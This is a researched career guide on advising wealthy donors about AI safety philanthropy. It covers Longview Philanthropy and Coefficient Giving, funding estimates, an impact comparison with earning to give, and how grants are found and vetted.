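# Advising Major Donors on AI Safety as a Career

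## What does an adviser to major AI safety donors do?

An adviser to major AI safety donors helps wealthy people decide how much to give towards reducing the risks of advanced AI, when to give it, and which organisations to support. AI safety here covers technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, work on laws and standards, and training people for both. The adviser explains the field to the donor, brings them specific projects, makes sure the money arrives, and later reports on what it achieved. The main example of such an organisation is Longview Philanthropy, a nonprofit with offices in London, Washington and San Francisco.

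A donor adviser leaves the final decision to the donor. A grantmaker finds and investigates projects and decides, or recommends, which to fund. Some grantmakers run a pooled fund, choosing grants with money from several donors. People considering either job often compare it with earning to give, which means taking a higher-paid job to donate much of the extra income.

At Longview, donor advising and grantmaking overlap. Koji Flynn-Do, its AI Donor Advisor, both advises philanthropists and investigates AI grants, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About* page. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), a job notice from June, lists donor advising as an optional part of a grantmaker's role, with tasks such as talking donors through the policy landscape and writing recommendations for them. Some grantmakers elsewhere also have to persuade donors. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking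 for AI safety*, an August 2026 career review that covers grantmaking but not donor advising, describes roles in which the grantmaker needs approval directly from the funder, who usually knows less about the field and cares more about whether a grant excites them personally.

Who makes the final decision can also vary between gifts from the same donor. The donor decides when giving directly to a recommended organisation, but leaves the decision to the fund's grantmakers when giving to a pooled fund.

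### How much money the field has

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, estimates in the same review of grantmaking that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and supplied the 2025 figure privately. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropic spending on AI safety totaled under $5 billion up to the middle of 2026.

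Coefficient Giving's own figures are newer and slightly different. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Those sums cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations), so grants for AI policy may account for the gap between $351 million and $400 million. By the same measure, Coefficient was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, was almost as large as the 2024 total.

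Other funders are much smaller. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an independent digest that relies partly on best guesses, puts 2025 giving at $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million for the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, by the digest's count, but may give $250 million in 2026.

### Longview Philanthropy

Longview comes second in that digest, at $60 million for 2025. Longview directed that amount across all its work, including nuclear weapons policy, so the figure overstates the AI safety share by an unknown amount. The total was more than twice that of 2024, and Longview reached it with 24 staff.

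Estimates for 2026 differ widely. In a job notice, *Account Manager, Advising* (2025), Longview Philanthropy expected to pass $100 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a figure of $350 million. Its compiler estimated the full year by doubling the increase in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. A few very large gifts in the spring could distort this outsider's extrapolation, which also doesn't subtract money for nuclear work. But if the website counted the same things at both dates, Longview had passed its own forecast by June.

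The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. According to the staff list on its website, by November 2026 it had 35 staff besides her: ten on AI grantmaking, four on nuclear weapons policy, nine in advising, ten in operations, the chief executive, Simran Dhaliwal, and her chief of staff. The advising department manages relationships with donors, events and the materials donors read. The grantmaking department finds and investigates the projects that advisers present to donors.

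Longview Philanthropy's *Chief Partnerships Officer*, a recruitment notice for the head of the advising department, describes the whole service as independent and free to donors. Other funders, including Coefficient, cover the running costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy general support October 2024* (2024) records a Coefficient grant of about $15 million.

### One donor's path through the service

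Suppose a woman who has sold a software company wants to give away a few million dollars a year and knows about AI only from newspapers. She may well reach Longview through another donor, since existing clients introduce people they know. Before a meeting, staff research her interests, past giving, wealth and connections.

Her gifts would exceed $1 million a year, the level at which Longview Philanthropy offers its full service. That service begins with education in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons policy or all three, depending on what she already knows. Coefficient Giving runs a similar program. Its *Learning journeys* describes eight sessions for one donor, some in person and some by video, with Coefficient's staff and outside experts. The staff adjusted the later sessions as they learned what the donor cared about, and finished by recommending a portfolio of grants. These sessions covered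 global health, but the format would suit AI equally well.

Longview also teaches donors in groups. It held two summits in 2024, in Napa in April and in Stockholm in September, for several dozen very wealthy donors, advisers and heads of foundations. In its notice for the head of advising, Longview says such events are meant to widen its network, educate donors, and give them a community of people doing the same thing. Longview estimated that the guests at the two summits could together give hundreds of millions of dollars over the next few years, but this is little evidence of what they went on to do. In 2025 the nuclear team organised another summit for signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Longview has introduced three of its own donors to the Pledge, and all three signed.

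After the briefings and the meetings with experts, the donor and her adviser decide how much to give, how fast, and in which areas. Longview Philanthropy's grantmakers then look for projects that fit this strategy and send her a written report on each one they recommend. According to Longview's *Grantmaking* page, the report summarizes how the grant would lead to the hoped-for result, then gives the premises, the evidence, the best case against the grant, and the staff's reasons for recommending it anyway. It also includes numerical predictions of the main outcomes and a plan for tracking them.

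She can decline, but if she agrees, staff check the grantee before any money moves. They review its governance, confirm its registration with the relevant regulator, and ask about any big changes it expects. She can pay from her own foundation or from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that holds money she has already donated until she recommends where to send it. She can instead contribute to one of Longview's own funds, and Longview then makes the transfer. The grantee signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions from her or Longview.

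After the grant is made, Longview staff check in regularly with the grantee. They assess whether the grant has made the world better, how it has performed against expectations, and whether they would make it again, and they report the outcomes to the donor. If the grantee wants a renewal, Longview does a new investigation. An obvious weakness is that Longview is evaluating its own recommendations. The written predictions give the donor some protection against a flattering account if she goes back and reads them.

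### Three kinds of client

The software founder is close to what Longview calls a traditional philanthropist. These donors typically give seven or eight figures a year and may support a range of causes, including AI safety. Much of the adviser's work with them is explaining why AI safety deserves money at all.

A second group of donors already accepts that advanced AI carries serious risks, and some of them are technical experts. They want an adviser to help them give faster, give more, or choose better. In its notice for account managers, Longview Philanthropy sought one person well versed in AI safety for the expert donors and another with experience of handling very large gifts for the traditional ones. It expected many of its new donors to work in the AI industry or own equity in it.

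That expectation looks sound after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that new philanthropic assets, mostly from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings, would reach $370 billion. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, put that at roughly $40 billion of giving a year, assuming donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. That sum covers all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Berger said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because the Anthropic donors will each decide for themselves.

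The third group gives less. In 2025 Longview opened a lighter service for people who want to give over $100,000 a year to AI safety and already understand the case for doing so. They get an introductory call with the chief executive or an AI programme officer, the AI team's top grant recommendations, and access to a private fund. Longview may also hold a group session or dinner for them, like those it held for finance professionals in December 2024 and for employees of a technology company in February 2025. They do not get the tailored education or the full strategy work.

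Longview Philanthropy justifies the lighter service by pointing to gaps that the largest donors leave. Some projects cannot take money from a given funder, or can take it only from donors in a particular country. Others would benefit from depending less on one source. Longview thinks a donation that fills such a gap can be several times more valuable than one from an existing donor. This is Longview's own judgement, from a post inviting people to give, but the reasoning is plausible because one funder supplies most of the field's money.

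### Longview's funds

Donors who would rather not choose individual grants can use one of four funds.

| Fund | What it supports | Who can give |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Work on catastrophic risks from new technology, including AI | Anyone |
| Frontier AI Fund | Research, engineering, fieldbuilding, communications and advocacy on the most advanced AI systems | Donors giving over $100,000 |
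| Digital Sentience Fund | Work bearing on the wellbeing of AI systems, should they turn out to have any | Donors giving over $100,000 |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Anyone, through a public version; donors giving over $100,000, through a private one |

The public and private funds differ greatly in size. The Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview created with the donor organisation Giving What We Can, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each (Longview Philanthropy, 2025). The Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*.

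Longview sends reports on the private funds only to donors and prospective donors. Longview says this lets the funds back riskier or confidential projects. The restriction also means outsiders can judge the small fund much better than the large one.

The funds also differ in purpose, and a donor may trust one but not another. One commenter on Longview's 2025 announcement endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but doubted that broad work on digital sentience would do much to prevent an AI takeover or improve the long-run future. The fund's manager replied that improving the long-run future was his aim, and that general research and fieldbuilding were among the best ways to do that.

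### Coefficient Giving as an adviser

Coefficient is an adviser as well as a funder. It grew out of work for one client, Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and still serves as the foundation's outsourced staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us* page, it now offers other major donors free, tailored help. Its *Custom grant portfolios* describes one arrangement in which donors receive vetted recommendations monthly, quarterly or annually. They can then pay the grantees themselves or have Coefficient handle the contracts, payments and reporting.

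Coefficient Giving moved over $250 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, according to its spring 2026 job notice, *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives the figure as "over $200 million", more than double the year before. The two statements are compatible, and both cover every cause Coefficient works on, from malaria to farm animals. On AI safety specifically, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient is advising dozens of other funders, some with billions of dollars to give.

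The managing director Coefficient Giving sought in 2026 would take over a partnerships team of around a dozen people and build an advisory practice for the largest new philanthropists. Coefficient Giving eventually wants to direct more than $1 billion a year from donors beyond Good Ventures, and expects AI safety and biosecurity to be a key part of the work. It does not insist that these donors stay, and would also count it as a success to help a new philanthropist choose causes and hire staff for an independent foundation.

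## Does advising donors achieve more than earning to give?

The main argument for becoming a donor adviser is that someone on an ordinary salary can influence where millions of dollars go each year, while few people can give that much themselves. In an October 2021 review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours reasoned that making $10 million of annual giving 10% more effective does as much good as donating about $1 million. It thought the best grantmakers could create value equal to millions or tens of millions of dollars in donations each year.

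80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* applies similar reasoning to a wider group of jobs, including grantmaking at Longview and Coefficient. Someone who helps ten people into valuable AI safety roles is responsible for a fraction of what all ten achieve, and that fraction depends on what the ten would have done without that help.

80,000 Hours does not seem to have compared donor advising directly with earning to give. The 2021 review mentions advising only as a related path, which people can try part-time while earning to give. To compare the two, readers have to combine 80,000 Hours' separate pages on grantmaking and earning to give with figures for donor advising from elsewhere.

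### A worked example

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* uses the example of Jeff Kaufman, who was a software engineer at Google. In its illustration, he earns $250,000 a year and donates half, or $125,000.

Longview's $60 million in 2025, divided among 24 staff, comes to $2.5 million each. Assume that each employee costs $200,000 a year. That cost belongs in the calculation because whoever pays for the adviser could have given the money to AI safety projects instead. To match the engineer, the adviser has to make up for both his donation and her own cost:

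(125,000 + 200,000) / 2,500,000 = 13%

She achieves more by advising than by earning to give if her counterfactual share is above 13%. That share is the percentage of the money that would not have reached equally good projects without her.

The $200,000 figure may be too low. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy granted $15,162,840 for Longview's running costs. If the grant lasted two years, it came to about $316,000 a year for each of 24 staff, which raises the threshold to 18%. If it lasted one year, the threshold is 30%.

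The $2.5 million is also an average, and the effect of one more hire can differ greatly from it. The figure includes money for nuclear weapons policy. A few large donors may account for much of the total, and they might have given just as much if Longview had employed one person fewer. If a twenty-fifth employee brought in only $1 million, a third of it would have to be additional for her to match the engineer. She could also add more than the average, for instance by freeing a senior adviser to work with a billionaire.

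### How much of the money is due to the adviser?

A donor who has always supported hospitals might give $1 million to AI safety after a year of briefings. He would almost certainly not have done so without them, so nearly all of that money is new to the field. Estimating the adviser's impact still requires subtracting the good the money would have done at the hospital. *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* describes educating and advising new major AI donors as Longview's core work.

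By contrast, an engineer at an AI company who already worries about the technology would probably have given to AI safety anyway, so an adviser can only help her choose better, give sooner or give more. A 10% improvement, as in 80,000 Hours' example, would not be enough, because 10% of $2.5 million is $250,000 and the adviser needs $325,000.

So the adviser's case depends heavily on finding some donors who would otherwise have given elsewhere or not at all. Suppose a fifth of her $2.5 million is new to the field, and she makes the rest 10% more effective. She then adds the equivalent of $700,000, or 28% of the total, which is clearly more than the engineer adds. These proportions are invented, and Longview's public totals don't separate new money from money the field would have received anyway.

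The result also depends on who, if anyone, would have taken the job instead. If the runner-up would have added $560,000, four-fifths as much, the adviser's own contribution is only $140,000, barely more than the engineer's donation. Her cost doesn't count here because Longview would have paid someone either way. If Longview would have left the post empty, her contribution is $500,000 ($700,000 minus her cost of $200,000), four times what the engineer gives.

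Several people can claim credit for the same grant. The donor supplied the money, a grantmaker found the project, and the adviser persuaded the donor to consider it. If the grant needed all three, each can truthfully say that the whole sum depended on them, and adding up their claims counts the same dollars three times. Someone choosing a career can avoid dividing the credit by asking what would change if she took the job. The engineer who earns to give should ask the same about his donation, which achieves little unless somebody has found a good use for it.

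A high counterfactual share isn't always a good sign. In its 2026 review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours warns that other funders may have passed over a proposal for good reasons. An adviser who persuades a donor to support such a project may have moved the money to a worse use.

### Is the shortage of advisers or of grantmakers?

The runner-up for a job matters less if good candidates are scarce, and Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they are. He estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient often hires nobody instead.

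Muehlhauser made his estimate while advertising jobs, and it applies to grantmakers at the largest funder in the field. He says most of the money would otherwise be granted later, so a new grantmaker adds the benefit of granting it sooner rather than the full $30 million. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by a tenth, granting $30 million one year earlier is still worth $3 million.

One commenter, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that spending the money had to be delayed. He named five organisations that he thought could put another $10 million to good use straight away. He also pointed out that the fund's temporary staff move millions after a month or two of investigation. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund may be doing harm if it doesn't.

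Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, its extra work may fall below Coefficient's standard, or Coefficient may lack the staff to look at it again so soon. He also expected the new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which means identifying missing projects and recruiting people to start them. Active grantmaking takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, by a member of Coefficient's technical team, also disputes that the job consists of sorting proposals.

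The reply is a reasonable defence of hiring for active grantmaking, but a less convincing explanation of why money has to go unspent, since the commenter's five organisations already existed and Coefficient had funded most of them before.

Muehlhauser says "grant and investment advisors" are scarce, but the people he describes vet projects and recruit founders, which is grantmaking. There is less evidence that donor advisers are scarce. Coefficient Giving says in its job notice, *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, that the Bay Area has a growing group of donors ready to give large sums, and that it expects to advise on hundreds of millions of dollars a year in new funding for global catastrophic risks. Longview Philanthropy also reports that new donors want advice on when, how much and where to give. Both organisations want more advisers, but neither notice shows that advisers are hard to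 find.

If the main constraint is a shortage of grantmakers, an adviser who brings in another $10 million may only add to the money waiting to be granted. But Muehlhauser also says that money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient's. An adviser who finds a new donor adds to this scarcer money, and can direct it to organisations that need to depend less on Coefficient.

### Founders and early employees

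The comparison changes for people who can give far more than the engineer. The table still assumes a cost of $200,000 and shows how much of the money would have to be due to the adviser or grantmaker.

| Annual donations when earning to give | Share needed by an adviser directing $2.5 million | Share needed by a grantmaker moving $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | 13% | 1% |
| $1 million | 48% | 4% |
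| $2.3 million | 100% | 8% |
| $5 million | Impossible | 17% |

Anyone who can reliably donate more than $2.3 million a year would do better to earn to give than to become an average adviser at Longview. A founder's donations are much less certain. Someone with a one-in-twenty chance of giving away $100 million after ten years has expected donations of $500,000 a year. To match that, an adviser needs a share of 28%, the same as in the invented example above.

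Early employees of a successful AI company may be in a stronger position. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three for one, and those from newer employees one for one. About half of its roughly 5,300 employees take part. They have pledged around $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each, according to an estimate by TechCrunch. Together, the pledges and matches would average nearly $29 million per participant, although the earliest staff probably account for much of the total.

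These sums are a weaker reason to stay at the company than they appear, because an employee who leaves to advise donors can still give away the shares she already owns. She should compare the new job only with what she would earn from now on by staying. Someone joining Anthropic today gets the smaller match and has missed most of the rise in the company's value.

### What happened to the giving forecast

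The argument from scarce staff depends partly on how much money is coming. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) forecasts $37–100 billion a year in new giving to all causes. 80,000 Hours names Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation as the sources, but the largest part of the Anthropic money comes from the company's founders.

Her total of $370 billion in assets consisted of about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake, $90 billion pledged by Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. The lower figure is a tenth of that total. The higher figure assumes that both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year. She calls the result intended spending because donors won't spend the money if they find nothing they want to fund.

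So far, Ransohoff's forecast of the assets from Anthropic looks too low. She assumed a valuation of $900 billion, but the company listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. At the closing price on 23 November, the founders' pledges and the employees' matched donations were worth about $190 billion, compared with her figure of $150 billion. She also did not count the shares worth $74 billion that the company has put into a new Public Benefit Fund.

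Very little of this money is available yet. Most shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the founders face restrictions for up to a year. The fund has announced no timetable for payments. Canelakes notes that Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, so they have no legal force. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10% a year as a plausible rate of spending, but warns that outcomes could vary very widely because so much depends on two volatile companies.

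AI safety will receive only part of what donors spend. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a scenario model, starts from a figure for total assets close to Ransohoff's and estimates that about $6.8 billion a year would go to AI safety in the strict sense. Its assumptions about payout rates and donors' choice of causes could easily be wrong. But even a quarter of that would exceed what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026, and the field would need more people to help donors spend it well.

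### Should donors give now or later?

Some donors may do better to wait. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. They think a donor who foresees this could plausibly grow their investments 10- to 100-fold. By then, AI systems could also do much of the work that organisations now struggle to hire people for.

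They raise several objections to their own argument. Other new money may crowd out the donor's, the donor's values may change while waiting, and learning to give well may take years of practice that AI labour can't shorten. They also think the case is much weaker for small donors, so it applies to many of Longview's clients but hardly to the engineer giving $125,000.

In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which makes grants and would welcome more donations, recommends 30–50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It points out that future AI donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow along with that of a donor who waits. A gift of $1 billion might be half of this year's funding. If the donor invested it instead and everyone's investments grew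 tenfold, the resulting $10 billion could be only a hundredth of annual giving.

That comparison is too simple because it assumes that a donor's influence depends only on their share of total giving. Manifund makes the stronger point that new organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust, and money given later cannot make up for the lost time. Founders may also not wait for funding. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. She thinks they would probably not have started their organisation if Coefficient had been slower with its grant.

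The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill also wants donors to fund the best current opportunities, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, especially those that would help them give more effectively later. So an adviser has good reason to recommend that most clients make some early grants to new organisations, even if the rest of their money stays invested. Waiting may sometimes be the right advice, but it adds nothing to the money an adviser moves that year, so an organisation that judges its advisers by money moved gives them a reason to recommend spending too soon.

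### Who benefits from the argument

Much of the case for this work comes from organisations with a stake in it. Coefficient, which funds both Longview and 80,000 Hours, is recruiting grantmakers and donor advisers. The 2026 review of grantmaking relies partly on interviews with Coefficient's staff, and its author used to work there. 80,000 Hours discloses all of this at the top of the review.

Because of these ties, candidates should treat figures such as the $30 million as a recruiter's estimate. The estimates may still be right, and Coefficient's staff know better than outsiders how much money is waiting. Donors also have reason to be careful, because Longview might hesitate to criticise the funder that pays for its staff, although it charges donors nothing and so has no need to please them for fees.

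### Moral risks

The best-known cautionary example of earning to give is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of giving his fortune away. The exchange went bankrupt, billions of dollars of customers' money went missing, and he is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. 80,000 Hours had promoted him as an example and later wrote that it was ashamed of having done so. It concludes that people should not take harmful jobs to donate, even if they believe the donations would outweigh the harm.

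80,000 Hours thinks the danger of corruption is greatest for people who try to become extremely rich, and small for an accountant or an engineer. The usual risk for them is that they gradually stop donating. 80,000 Hours recommends making public pledges and having friends who also give. The decision is harder for some people who want to earn to give at an AI company, because they may believe its products are the danger they hope to reduce.

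A donor adviser has less opportunity to commit fraud on that scale, but she depends on clients who may have that opportunity. If her largest client's fortune looks suspicious, she has a reason not to ask how it was made. A client who owns shares in an AI company may also be reluctant to support rules that would lower the value of those shares, and an adviser who wants to keep the client may never suggest supporting them.

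80,000 Hours advises anyone who might become very rich to stay close to trusted people who are strong-willed enough to object. A donor adviser could be one of those people, but only if her employer would rather lose the client than have her stay quiet.

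## How do advisers find and evaluate projects to fund?

A donor adviser can recommend only projects that somebody has found and checked. Even where grantmakers do that work, as at Longview, the adviser has to know a project well enough to answer a client's questions about it.

### Finding projects

Longview Philanthropy says its grantmakers begin with a longlist compiled from their own research and from suggestions by experts they know. Townsend (2023) reviewed this grantmaking for the donor organisation Giving What We Can in *Evaluation report*. The size of Longview's network surprised him, and he saw a list of projects that its staff had helped to start or shape.

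Grantmakers elsewhere also look for leads at conferences and in new research. In its review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours suggests asking people with interesting ideas what they would do with a million dollars. As an example of active grantmaking, it describes how Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, noticed that fellowships had a good record of developing AI safety talent. He suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, until then a research group, start one to teach practical policy skills. Its leaders had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded them to go ahead.

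A funder that wants more work on a neglected subject can publish a call for proposals. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for changes to AI chips, or to the software on them, that make it easier to verify how people use the chips. One such change would make it possible to confirm roughly where a chip is, which would help the United States enforce its export controls. Servers in known places would send signals to the chip and use the time it took to reply to estimate how far away it was. Longview wanted a prototype accurate within about 100 to 500 kilometres.

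Longview asked applicants to start with at most 300 words and advised them to spend less than an hour writing. Staff aimed to reply within a month, help promising applicants write a full proposal, and decide within three months of receiving it. They also looked for people to found an organisation that would build a secure processor able to enforce many different rules on a chip. Longview was considering a first grant of $2 million to $10 million for it.

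Longview's other 2025 example concerned digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences. Longview's *Request for Proposals* on the subject, issued with Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund, identified a shortage of people as the main obstacle, so the funders favoured conferences, mentoring and new organisations. In 2026, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* asked for more specific research, for example on whether an AI system could experience something as good or bad. Longview's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, from the same year, covered subjects such as AI systems with secret loyalties and the misuse of autonomous weapons.

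A call for proposals can attract far more applications than a funder will support. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people, received just over 350 in 2024. It funded three and asked two more applicants for revisions, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). It then made its guidelines more specific and decided to ask only the best applicants for a full proposal. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals and new projects, accepted 159 of 825 applications (19%) over eleven months. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of the quality of the grants, because it may reflect either high standards or a call that attracted unsuitable applicants.

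### Investigating a proposal

Longview investigates the most promising projects in two stages. Staff first ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case depends on, how competent the key people are, what similar work has achieved, and how the project could fail or do harm. In the second stage, they resolve the remaining questions, settle the budget and write down predictions. Longview recommends the grant only if at least two team members consider it exceptional.

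Advisers need to look especially closely at how a project would have an impact when someone else must act on its results. A design for a more secure chip achieves nothing if no manufacturer uses it, so Longview asked applicants for hardware funding how their work would influence the industry. For instance, they might build a product to sell to chipmakers or answer a technical question that later developers would face.

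Judging the people behind a project can be harder than judging the project. The 80,000 Hours review of grantmaking gives an example, blended from several real cases, of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff. The applicant has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with their current team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to count the past behavior against the proposal and, if she funds it, how to watch for a recurrence.

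Applicants supply much of the information about themselves, and they may exaggerate or flatter the grantmaker. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to know how much of the praise he received was due to his position of power. Applicants may also treat a grantmaker's passing suggestion as a condition of funding and change a sound plan to follow it. Grantmakers can reduce these problems by talking to applicants' former colleagues and to experts with no stake in the grant, and by saying clearly when a suggestion is optional.

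Townsend reviewed Longview's files on one technical grant, without naming the recipient. Another funder had referred the project to Longview. Staff consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best-qualified people for the task, and discussed the case with the previous funder. They checked references, considered what would happen without the money, and made some of the funding conditional on first-year performance. Townsend looked for a serious flaw in the reasoning and found none, but he lacked the expertise to check most of the technical premises.

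Other investigations were less thorough. In one older case, Longview recorded only good points about the people it was funding, and in at least one other, staff hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Longview mostly wrote shorter explanations for smaller grants, which is a sensible use of time if it still catches the serious problems.

Investigators also have to predict what other funders will do. If several of them like a project, each may hold back, hoping the others will pay. Longview used an explicit calculation to decide how much to recommend in one such case, and it sometimes agrees amounts with another funder. A large funder may also respond to a new grant by giving less to the same organisation, as Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* acknowledges. If a donor gives $100,000 and the large funder then gives $100,000 less, the project gains nothing, and the donor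 has in effect paid for whatever the large funder supports instead.

### When do calculations help?

Longview Philanthropy's 2025 job notice *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* lists estimating cost-effectiveness among the duties. But according to 80,000 Hours' review of grantmaking, AI safety grantmakers mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They find rough calculations more useful for parts of a decision, such as estimating how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass.

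Suppose a workshop on chip security would cost $120,000. A grantmaker expects 60 people to come and guesses that 5% of them will move into the field as a result. That is three people at $40,000 each, which she can compare with the cost of recruiting people through a fellowship. Estimating how much three more researchers would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder, because she would have to make up most of the numbers.

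An adviser has few results to check her guesses against. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms that worry the field may appear only in the future, which limits what funders can learn about which strategies work. Coefficient's standard in global health is that each dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, but it does not use this figure for AI safety.

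In 2023 Longview's staff ranked the available projects informally, rather than holding each grant to a fixed standard, and funded the best ones after considering whether to save the money for later. They told Townsend that they handled few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a formal standard up to date would take time away from investigations. Townsend found this persuasive. But Longview said it would reconsider if the number of grants grew, and the money it directs more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

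### Projects that others have turned down

A project that is still looking for money may have been unlucky, or other funders may have seen a serious problem with it. Good projects tend to find funding first, so the ones that remain are worse on average, an effect known as adverse selection.

Suppose 100 projects apply to a funder and 20 of them deserve support. The funder approves 80% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones, so it approves 16 good projects and 8 bad ones. Only 4 of the remaining 76 are good. An adviser with the same error rates who then chooses from those 76 would recommend about 3 good projects and 7 bad ones. Fewer than a third of her choices would be good, compared with two-thirds of the funder's.

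The numbers are invented, but they show why she should find out the reason for each refusal. If the funder had too few staff to read the application, or a legal restriction prevented the grant, the refusal isn't evidence about the project's quality. But if two funders separately heard bad things about the founder, she needs strong evidence before recommending the project. Longview asks digital sentience applicants what they would do without the money. Their answers may show whether another source of support exists, but she also needs to hear from the funders who said no.

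### Matching a project to a donor

Donors differ in what they want to support and in what their money can do. Longview Philanthropy says it uses the introductory call for its lighter service to match grants to a donor's interests, country and industry. A donor who made her fortune in software, for example, may prefer funding chip security to funding talks between American and Chinese officials. Her enthusiasm may lead her to give more, but an adviser who follows it too closely will neglect good projects that no client finds exciting.

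Longview looks for three kinds of gaps in funding. Some projects need more than the largest donors are likely to give. Others need a donor with a certain profile. A group that advises European officials on AI rules, for instance, might lose credibility if an American technology executive paid its costs. Still other projects can already raise money but would be safer or more credible with a wider range of funders.

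Several of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants in 2024 met this last need. The fund gave $733,000 to six European civil society organisations that officials had invited to help draft the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, according to Longview Philanthropy. That was more than half of the money it granted that year. The organisations needed money quickly, and from varied sources so that nobody could dismiss them as speaking for a single interest. The fund, which has many small donors, could provide both.

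Longview's grantmakers decide when to pay for a project from a fund and when to recommend it to an individual donor. According to another job notice, Longview Philanthropy's *AI Programme Director*, the head of the AI team makes the same choice and works with other funders to match donors' interests to projects. A pooled fund suits urgent grants because the money is already there. Longview Philanthropy (2025) says in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that its grantmakers can act within days and launch a call for proposals knowing they have money to award.

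A direct gift makes more sense when the project needs that particular donor, or when the sum would use up too much of a fund. It also suits donors who want to question the founders themselves and follow the work. This takes time, and an organisation that needs its money this month may not be able to wait.

### A grant to METR

In 2023 the Emerging Challenges Fund, then called the Longtermism Fund, awarded $220,000 to ARC Evals (now METR), which tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), the public report on that round of grants, explains why.

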